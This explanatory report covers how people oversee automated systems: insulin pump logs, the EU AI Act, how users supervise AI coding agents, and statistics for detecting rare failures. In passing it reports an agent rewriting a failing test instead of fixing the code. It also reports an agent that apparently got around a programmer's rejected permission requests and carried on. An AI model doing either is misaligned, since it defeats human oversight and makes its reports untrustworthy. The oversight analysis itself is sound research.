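Good automation makes missed mealtime doses harder to detect. In interviews with 24 users and parents for *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, people praised a closed-loop system for compensating for errors such as a forgotten mealtime dose. The software hides some of the patient's errors, much as safety drivers in robotaxi tests hide some of the driving software's failures. This is good for the patient, but a doctor who sees only the average glucose might not learn that doses are being missed until the sensor fails or the automation switches off.

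Pump logs also don't record why users leave automatic mode. The one person who withdrew from the first 670G trial felt too restricted by the protocol and by being unable to correct mildly high glucose with frequent extra doses. In a log, that person could look the same as someone who found the alarms annoying. Medtronic would have to ask users which problem they had, because it could fix the first by changing the algorithm's target and the second by changing the alarms.

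### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union will soon require more systematic records from some of these devices. Its AI Act classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Some dosing algorithms may not count as AI, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

For devices that are covered, three sets of duties matter most here:

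- **Logging:** Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including those that help to identify risks.
- **Human oversight:** Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
- **Monitoring after sale:** Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the device is in use.

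These duties add to existing medical device law, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates key implications for medtech*. Industry associations had asked for a single route through the device rules. Lawmakers rejected this in the final compromise but postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The requirements apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for screening job applicants, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

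The postponed part of the Act contains the classification rules and the duties on logging and oversight. The monitoring duty is in a separate chapter but applies only to high-risk systems. For medical devices, it should therefore in practice start on the same date. Models already on sale by then are exempt unless the manufacturer significantly changes their design.

The Act does not require pump makers to record why a user left automatic mode or to follow up with people who stop uploading. A manufacturer could keep complete logs from every active pump and still repeat the mistake of the 670G analysis. But Article 72 allows for data from sources other than the device, which could include clinics' records and calls to former users. Regulators could ask for these when they review a manufacturer's monitoring plan.

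## AI coding agents: how users supervise software that works alone

A coding agent uses a language model to read files, edit code and run commands until it finishes a task or needs help. Its log often shows why a user intervened, because users tell the agent in writing what they want and complain when they don't get it. An insulin pump's log, by comparison, may show that a user left automatic mode but not why.

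Users can approve every action the agent takes, watch and step in when something looks wrong, or leave the agent alone and check the result. The log records approvals and interruptions. But a user who watches closely without typing leaves the same record as one who is away from the desk, so researchers have to infer attention from the few actions users take.

### What a coding agent logs

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test. The agent searches the code, edits a file and requests permission to run a command. The programmer approves, then notices that the agent is rewriting the test instead of the program, and stops it. Logs of such work contain several kinds of event:

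- **Turn:** the agent's work from the user's instruction until it stops.
- **Tool call:** a single action, such as reading a file or running a command.
- **Permission request:** a pause before an action, until the user approves or rejects it. With auto-approval on, the agent goes ahead without one.
- **Interruption:** the user stops the agent during a turn.
- **Question:** the agent stops to ask for information or a decision.

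Companies use these words differently. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, uses "interruption" to mean that the software interrupts the user with a request. It reports that this happens in about 7% of chats in its automatic-review mode.

### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

These logs can contain trade secrets and passwords, so a company has good reason not to let its researchers read them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own language model, Claude, to do the reading. The study covers Claude Code, which is Anthropic's coding agent, and the public API, through which other companies build Claude into their products. The analysis works roughly like this:

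1. Researchers draw a sample of sessions or tool calls and write instructions for labelling them.
2. Claude reads each one in context and chooses a label, such as how complex the task is or whether a person seems to be involved. It can also answer "not inferable".
3. For open questions, such as why users interrupt, Claude describes each case and then groups similar ones.
4. The system leaves out groups with too few cases or customers, and the researchers work with the rest.

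Some measures, such as the length of a turn, come directly from the log and need no judgement. The others depend on Claude's labels, and privacy prevents researchers from checking a doubtful label by reading the customer's conversation. Anthropic validated the labels on internal data where it could. Claude was nearly always right when it decided that no person was involved in a tool call, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. This can happen when an agent moderates messages, because the people who wrote them are not supervising it. The figures for human involvement are therefore upper bounds.

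### The February 2026 results

| Measure | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Claude Code users who joined after 19 September 2025 |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users | The same users |
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | From under 25 minutes to over 45, October 2025 to January 2026 | All interactive use of Claude Code |
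| Tool calls with human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones | Public API |
| Interventions per session | From 5.4 to 3.3, August to December 2025 | Anthropic's own staff |

Only one turn in 1,000 lasts longer than the 99.9th percentile, so growth in that figure reflects very few turns. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed. Anthropic suggests that users were gradually trusting the agent with more, because the 99.9th percentile rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. The percentile then fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

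A long turn does not always involve much independent work. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the software analytics firm Jellyfish Research, describes an agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

The API figures imply that at least 33% of tool calls on complex tasks had no visible human involvement, compared with at least 13% on the simplest. Anthropic says this is likely because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who allow more independence.

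Anthropic cannot reliably link API calls into sessions, so it had to judge each call separately. If a customer's employees review the finished work in another system, that review will not appear in any call. An agent that makes 500 calls also counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single call. The main API sample contained 998,481 calls, which makes the percentages precise but does not solve either problem.

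### Are experienced users still watching?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approvals and interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the extra interruptions are a sign of active monitoring.

They are at least good evidence that experienced users as a group still pay some attention. But the interruption rate, like a safety driver's intervention rate, could rise for several reasons even if nobody became more watchful.

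The experienced users may be different kinds of people from most newcomers. Anthropic published its results five months after the first of these users joined, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Suppose five in six newcomers interrupt 4% of turns and the rest interrupt 10%, for an average of 5%. If enough of the first group quit to reverse those proportions, the average rises to 9%, although no individual has changed. Anthropic could test this by calculating how often the people who reached 750 sessions interrupted in their first ten.

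Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Users interrupt more on complex tasks, and the estimated value of the typical Claude Code task rose during roughly the same months. Comparing new and experienced users on tasks of similar complexity would show how much of the increase remains.

Experienced users may instead interrupt more often because the agent makes more mistakes in their sessions, where it does more and nobody vets its actions first. A new user can reject a bad command when the agent requests permission. With auto-approval on, an experienced user has to interrupt to stop the same command, so the log would contain more interruptions even if both users caught every mistake. Mistakes are a common reason to step in. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 65% said they intervened when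 the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, while 51% said they did so when it changed more than they had requested.

To test this explanation, researchers need a count of mistakes that doesn't depend on the user noticing them. Public logs may help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collects 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Reviewers could look for errors in a sample of such sessions without seeing how the user reacted, then compare users with different amounts of experience.

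The comparison also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that an instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions by the agent and one from an expert to about 12. Expertise in a subject is not the same as experience with the tool, but suppose the turns of new and experienced users differed by as much. Over 100 turns, new users would then interrupt 5 times in 500 actions and experienced users 9 times in 1,200. Experienced users would have nearly twice the rate per turn but a lower rate per 100 actions, 0.75 compared with 1.

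The most useful comparison may be a simple one between interruption rates in sessions with and without auto-approval. Anthropic's article gives separate trends for auto-approval and interruptions, but its argument depends on users interrupting more in the sessions where they have switched approvals off. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions are auto-approved, and users interrupt 3% of turns in those sessions and 13% in the others. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the average is still 9%, but the sessions with no approvals would have the least supervision.

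It would also help to know why experienced users interrupt more. Claude labelled 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% the user was supplying missing context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt more mostly because they are impatient, the increase is weak evidence about safety. Anthropic has the data to break these reasons down by users' level of experience.

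### Users approve nearly every request

Users have to respond to every permission request, which seems to make these requests a better measure of supervision. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, while rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate is partly to be expected even from careful users, because most requests probably concern routine commands, but Anthropic suspects that many people are clicking by reflex.

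To find out, it arranged a test with 1,053 testers hired by an outside firm. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

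This is much lower than the 39% of planted defects that programmers fixed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, though spotting a bad command in the middle of a task differs from checking finished code. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers whose files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was announcing a mode in which software reviews most actions instead of the user. But the fall during long sessions is harder to explain by low stakes alone, and it fits the idea that people stop reading after many similar requests.

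The approval rate could not have revealed this problem. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous, and users reject 300 requests, including 14 of the dangerous ones. The approval rate is 97%. If users rejected all 100 dangerous requests and the same number of harmless ones as before, it would be 96.1%.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that run without a request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. The increase to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or that users' rules had changed which commands still needed approval.

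Later figures will be even harder to compare, because Anthropic made its automatic mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. This change would increase auto-approval even if nobody's trust had changed. The people who still see every request may increasingly be those who chose to, so the approval rate could fall without any individual becoming more careful.

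Rejecting a coding agent's request may not stop it either. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. The programmer believed it had found a way around the refusals. An approval log would show a few rejections and then no more requests, so someone would have to read the later commands to learn whether the agent had complied with them.

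### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in the last months of 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its employees were giving Claude more autonomy and getting better results while needing to intervene less.

That may well be right, but less careful supervision could produce the same fall. Suppose the agent originally made 6 mistakes per session and employees corrected 5.4 of them. If it later made only 3.7, employees correcting 3.3 would still be catching about 90%. If it still made 6, they would be missing 2.7 per session instead of 0.6.

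The improved success rate favours the first explanation. However, it covers only the hardest category of task, whereas the number of interventions is averaged over sessions in general. Claude also judged whether its own work had succeeded. If supervision had become careless, some defects might have surfaced only after the session, too late for Claude or the employee to take them into account.

Interventions per session may have fallen because employees split their work into shorter sessions, or because new employees with simpler tasks started using the tool. It is also unclear what counts as an intervention. A typical customer session has only about four turns, so the 5.4 interventions per session probably include ordinary follow-up instructions, unless the employees' sessions were much longer.

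Anthropic could narrow this down by following the same employees on similar tasks and counting interventions per 100 actions. It would also need to trace defects found later to the sessions that produced them. If interventions and later defects both fell, the agent had probably improved, but if defects rose as interventions fell, employees were probably missing more defects.

Anthropic treats a rising interruption rate among experienced customers as a sign that they are monitoring the agent, but treats a falling number of interventions among its own staff as a sign of progress. Both readings can be true because the measures and the groups differ, but the counts alone don't establish either one.

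### What users know about the task

Anthropic's expertise study covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Much of their supervision therefore concerns the goal, and they can direct a session closely without choosing any commands.

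Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who tended to correct whom. This expertise is separate from programming skill. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert because they know exactly which rules a Python script must enforce.

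| Outcome | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Success with hard evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| The same, in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up with no code written, in sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

These figures adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. They give some support to the idea that people can let an agent do more without losing control, since experts got better results even though the agent did more work for each of their instructions.

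But the link between expertise and success may be weaker than the labels suggest, because Claude inferred both from the same transcript. When a session goes badly, the agent may keep correcting the user, who then looks like a novice, and when it goes well, the user may look more competent than they are. Anthropic checked some labels against telemetry and found that more than 90% of the sessions Claude classed as creating or changing code did involve code changes, but there is no similar record of users' expertise. Asking a sample of users about their background before they start would give a measure that doesn't depend on how the session turns out.

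The study also doesn't show whether experienced users monitor the agent. Experience with the agent is different from knowledge of the subject, so someone with 750 sessions may still be a novice at the subject of the next one. If Anthropic combined measures of both, it could check whether people interrupt more as they get used to the agent or mainly when they know enough to notice a mistake.

### What outsiders have found

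Anthropic can study only its own products, and other researchers cannot normally see its logs. In 2026 it ran a pilot that let three outside research groups design their own studies, but they received only aggregate results. The best independent evidence comes from programmers who chose to publish their sessions.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so it can be compared with Anthropic's figures.

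| Measure for Claude Code | Anthropic | SWE-chat, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% to about 9%, depending on experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much code the agent wrote |
| Questions from the agent | More frequent than interruptions | About 3% of turns, so less frequent than interruptions |

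Both sources report that most turns are short and a few are very long. They differ on whether Claude asks questions more often than users interrupt it, which matters because Anthropic presents the agent's questions as an important form of oversight. The difference may be partly because Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted only uses of a special tool for asking questions, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply.

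Interruptions in SWE-chat stayed roughly stable through September, even as the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Individual users may still have interrupted more as they gained experience, as Anthropic found, because new users kept joining and could have held the average down. Researchers could check this by following the same people over time, since most of the 589 users in the collection contributed more than one session.

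The agent had just finished a plan in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although finishing a plan accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. These users were correcting the agent before it changed any code, which fits how readily users rejected plans in Anthropic's data.

Interruptions are also only a small part of how users correct an agent. Users responded to roughly 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. A model assigned these labels too, but here people could check them by reading the conversations. The model's label matched the human one on whether a message was a complaint in 79 of 100 cases. If the model mislabels 21% of all messages, the true complaint rate could be anywhere from 25% to 67%, depending on the direction of the errors. If it mislabels 21% of complaints and 21% of other messages, the true rate is about 43%.

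SWE-chat probably leaves out some of the worst failures, because a session may never reach the public record if the user abandons the agent's work completely. Its users are also early adopters who work on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool.

Jellyfish Research used telemetry from its client companies. It classed human involvement as low in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. It measured involvement as the share of a turn's time in which a person is active, so a long turn can be classed as low even if the person does as much as in a short one. Two minutes of typing would be two thirds of a three-minute turn but only 2% of a 90-minute one. Jellyfish Research also cannot tell whether a person was interrupting the agent or just giving it more information.

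Surveys show more directly, though less reliably, whether people are watching. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and the researchers found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Salerno and colleagues found that a third of the 107 people who answered their questions on permissions had become less careful about permission requests over time.

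The survey respondents volunteered and described their own habits, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general. Still, their answers are a reason to doubt that experienced users replace each approval they give up with equally careful monitoring. Some clearly do keep watching, but to find out how many, a company would have to plant harmless faults in auto-approved sessions, with its users' consent, and count the faults they catch.

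### Checks that happen outside the session

Much of the supervision happens before the agent starts or after it stops. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers' oversight as beginning with configuration and planning and continuing through later verification. A developer may restrict the agent to one folder, let it run without interruption and then test the result thoroughly. A log of approvals and interruptions would not show the restriction or the testing, so the developer would look careless.

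In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52% of respondents said they checked the result after the agent had finished, and half said they set limits in advance. Many also read the reasoning that the agent displays, though 42% sometimes skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, raises the concern that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they work.

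Researchers can also check whether supervision worked by looking at the finished code. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept about 59% of the agent's lines overall when they saved their changes to the project, and 65% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code. They note that the higher figure could mean that the agent's code was better or that users examined it less.

They therefore also scanned the saved code for security weaknesses. Changes written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it all. This suggests that less scrutiny is at least part of the explanation. But the scanner can raise false alarms, and a third of its findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside components. Some of the gap may also reflect the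 kinds of project in which people let an agent write everything. A fairer test would compare similar changes to the same project, only some of which a person had reviewed line by line before saving.

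## How much data it takes to detect a new problem

Counts of late takeovers, interruptions and crashes vary by chance, even when neither the machine nor its users have changed. An analyst needs to know how large a rise chance alone could produce before treating one as a new problem. A low count is reassuring only if the data were sufficient to reveal a problem.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

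Suppose each of n trips independently has the same small probability p of a crash. The probability that all n trips end without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This equals 5% when np ≈ 3. The rule of three follows: if an event has not happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 trips without a crash, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

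*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise call an operation safe because nothing went wrong in a small number of cases. The same formula appears in ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard sets the failure-free test distance at −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and α is the accepted risk of passing a system whose rate is exactly A. With α = 0.05, the distance is about 3/A.

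The rule gives an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. If a side effect doesn't appear in a trial of 300 patients, the rule puts its rate at no more than 1 in 100, but the true rate could be one in a million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that when drug regulators use the rule to label such side effects, the side effects can look more common than they are.

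NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes than that, its operator would need about 273 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000011) without a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated 275 million using the 2013 rate.

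A single fatal crash greatly increases the amount of data needed. The table uses the largest expected number of crashes that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing the observed number or fewer.

| Fatal crashes during the test | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 573 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 705 million |

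Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Even with no fatal crashes, that would only just have been enough to show that it matched the national fatality rate. The company says it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. The comparison is rough because one crash can kill several people, and because the national rate includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets.

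All of this assumes the log contains every event. If it captures only a share c of them, the bound becomes 3/(c × n), so missing half the crashes doubles the highest crash rate consistent with a clean record. Ford would have had trouble estimating c, since it learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from an online forum. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

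### Detecting a doubling

Early indicators accumulate much faster than deaths. Suppose a manufacturer counts late takeovers, in which the driver responds too slowly when the car hands back control. The usual rate is 1 per 10,000 handovers, and a new problem doubles it.

In 50,000 handovers, the manufacturer should expect m = 5 late takeovers at the old rate and m = 10 at the new one. If the events are independent, the probability of exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution:

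P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ ÷ k!

Here k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. Suppose the alarm sounds at a count of 10 or more. P(k) summed from k = 0 to k = 9 is 0.968 when m = 5, so the alarm sounds falsely about 3% of the time. The same sum is 0.458 when m = 10, so the alarm detects the doubling only 54% of the time.

| Handovers | Expected events, before and after | Alarm at | False alarms | Doublings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
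| 50,000 | 5 and 10 | 8 | 13% | 78% |
| 50,000 | 5 and 10 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 200,000 | 20 and 40 | 29 | 3% | 97% |

With a fixed amount of data, the manufacturer can catch more doublings only by accepting more false alarms. Four times as much data nearly eliminates this tradeoff. If handovers happen as often as Super Cruise's disengagements did in the MIT study, about once every 21 miles, collecting 200,000 of them would take about 4.2 million miles of driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each cover 20 assisted miles a day would drive that far in three weeks. The same fleet would need almost four years to drive the 273 million miles in the calculation for deaths.

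Smaller changes take much more data to detect. A 20% rise in late takeovers would take about 3.9 million handovers to detect as reliably as the doubling in the last row. Kalra and Paddock found the same problem with deaths. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 50% chance of demonstrating it after 5 billion miles, and would need 11 billion for an 80% chance. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, 161 million miles would give the same 80% chance.

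Large differences show up quickly. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than expected from its human benchmark, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, though an error in the benchmark could explain part of it.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several well-known mileage estimates, including Kalra and Paddock's, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock, however, used that distribution only when they expected more than 30 failures. The Poisson distribution handles small counts, but it can also mislead if the events are not independent.

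In the study of new Autopilot users, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Suppose late takeovers also cluster, with four from each driver who has any. The expected 20 events would then come from only 5 drivers, and 8 such drivers would be enough to set off the alarm at 29. This clustering raises the chance of reaching that threshold from 3% to 13%. Counting affected drivers as well as events would guard against this.

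### Checking every month

The 3% false-alarm rate applies to each check, so repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the manufacturer examines 200,000 new handovers every month and sounds the alarm at 29, it has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes.

Repeated testing can also make an unsafe system look safe. A car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the failure-free driving test. If the company can restart the test after each failure, the chance of passing within five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. This is why *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rules out extending such a test after a failure.

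Control charts are the standard tool for routine checks. The analyst plots each month's count on a chart with a centre line at the expected value and limits three standard deviations above and below it. For a Poisson count, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected value. If 20 late takeovers are expected a month, the standard deviation is about 4.5 and the limits are 6.6 and 33.4.

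The alarm now sounds at a count of 34 instead of 29, which cuts the chance of a false alarm on the high side to about 0.3% a month, or 3% a year. However, the chart now catches a doubling in the first month 85% of the time instead of 97%, though the chance of missing it two months in a row is only about 2%. A count below the lower limit is also worth investigating, since it may mean that drivers have improved or that a sensor has stopped recording.

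A chart with only these limits reacts slowly to small, lasting changes. Counts of 27, 28, 26 and 29 in successive months all fall inside the limits, but they total 110, and the manufacturer expected 80. The standard deviation of the four-month total is √80, or about 8.9, so the excess is more than three standard deviations. A cumulative chart detects this kind of change by adding each month's excess to a running total.

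A company that tracks 50 measures this way should still expect one or two false alarms a year. It can treat each alarm as a reason to review the cases and check whether the increase continues in new data.

### When most alerts are false

Looking for individual flights on which the pilots were confused is a different problem from following a monthly count. Let b be the share of flights that involve confusion, s the detector's sensitivity (the share of those flights that it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of other flights that it flags). The share of alerts that are correct is:

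(s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose 1 flight in 1,000 involves confusion, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 flights, 100 involve confusion and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 flights. Of its 1,089 alerts, 90 are correct, or about 8%, so an analyst would review about 12 flagged flights on average to find one case.

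Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alerts to only 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%. A detector for rare events therefore needs, above all, to produce few false alarms on normal flights.

The number of alerts is also a poor measure of how common confusion is. If confusion doubled, the detector would produce only 89 more alerts, while a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because of a new approach procedure at one airport, would produce 100 more.

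Analysts who cannot describe a problem in advance can use anomaly detection, which NASA researchers used to search flight data for unusual records. The software scores each record by how far it departs from normal, so it can detect unusual combinations of values that separate limits on each value would miss.

Suppose brake pressure and deceleration normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. In one takeover, brake pressure is 1.5 standard deviations above average and deceleration is 1.5 below. Neither value is unusual alone, since about 13% of readings are at least that far from average. But the difference between them is 3, and that difference normally has a standard deviation of only √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or about 0.45. The difference is therefore almost seven of its own standard deviations from average, which might indicate ice or a failing brake.

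If an airline sets its software to flag the most unusual 1% of flights, it will get 1% no matter how safe the month was, so a flagged flight is not necessarily dangerous. Oza and Stephens point out that a narrower definition of "unusual" reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. They also want software to find precursors, such as a speed at the start of the descent above which the aircraft is unacceptably likely to be flying too fast at 1,000 feet.

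To measure s and f, a company has to record which kind of error its software made. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use the example of a safety monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses two hazards. A log that lists just "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed four hazards. They show that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

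### When the mix of use changes

An overall rate can fall while every part of it gets worse. Suppose a company measures how often users of a coding agent intervene, and sorts the sessions by difficulty:

| | Easy sessions | Hard sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 of 500 (2%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |
| After | 27 of 900 (3%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) |

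The overall rate nearly halves because far more of the sessions are now easy, even though users intervene one and a half times as often in both kinds of session. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The company can remove the effect by applying the new rates to the old mix of sessions, which gives 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 30% = 16.5%, up from 11%.

Moving a fleet to a different city can change its crash rate substantially, even if the driving stays the same. Waymo's benchmarks put human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet of average human drivers that moved from San Francisco to Phoenix would appear to become 71% safer. Waymo therefore weights its benchmark by where its cars drive, but it cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

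Pooling data can also hide an exception. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an IIHS study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but more in Austin. Waymo's figures to June 2026 show fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in Austin, though they cover a different kind of crash and a longer period.

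Splitting the data reveals such exceptions but weakens each comparison. If the manufacturer divides its 200,000 handovers equally among four types of road, each has 50,000, and the chance of detecting a doubling on any one type drops from 97% to 54%. With four alarms instead of one, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 12%. It makes sense to choose a few divisions in advance, based on what is likely to affect the risk.

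### When an update resets the baseline

Control charts need a stable period from which to calculate the expected count, and a software update can suddenly end that period. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. It expresses doubt that results from earlier versions of machine-learning software can be applied to later ones, because engineers cannot explain well enough how the models work.

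On this view, very little evidence would accumulate. Waymo's cars were covering about 4 million driverless miles a week in early 2026. If the company changed the software every four weeks, each version would drive about 16 million miles. With no fatal crash over that distance, the upper bound on the version's fatal crash rate would be 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the national death rate.

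Waymo instead pools data across software releases, because dividing the mileage by release would reduce statistical power. It relies on separate tests to decide whether each new version is ready. But pooled results are slow to reveal a bad update. If the crash rate doubled in the latest 16 million of 271 million miles, the overall rate would rise by only 6%.

A short baseline weakens the comparison as well. Suppose the manufacturer saw 5 late takeovers in the 50,000 handovers before an update and 10 in the 50,000 after it. If the update changed nothing, each of the 15 events was equally likely to fall in either period. The chance of at least 10 falling in the second period is 15%, compared with 3% when the manufacturer knew the old rate exactly.

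In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) look for a compromise between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They calculate the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety that is consistent with these beliefs. By this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones.

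The exchange rate depends heavily on the assessor's beliefs, and each additional mile of winter driving adds less than the one before. The method does not yet cover software changes, for which "no worse than before" is harder to justify because an update can fix one fault and introduce another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also describes the risks of extrapolating a trend in disengagements to support safety claims.

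Where possible, a better solution is to give the update to a random half of the cars first. Both halves then drive in the same weeks, weather and traffic, so the manufacturer does not need an old baseline. It still needs enough events in each half, and it should stop the test early if the updated cars do much worse.

### Checking a proxy against outcomes

Late takeovers are worth counting only if they are related to harm. Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for Britain's Department for Transport, suggest checking what happened each time a measure crossed its threshold. In their example, 10% of the events are collisions, 60% are clear risks such as near-collisions and 30% are false alarms. They consider this measure seven times as useful as counting collisions alone. If all the events other than collisions were false alarms, the measure would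 add nothing to a count of collisions.

The factor of seven holds only if a near-collision is as informative as a collision. It also depends on who defines "near-collision". Simpson, a safety researcher at the British transport research organisation TRL, notes that the term has no widely accepted definition.

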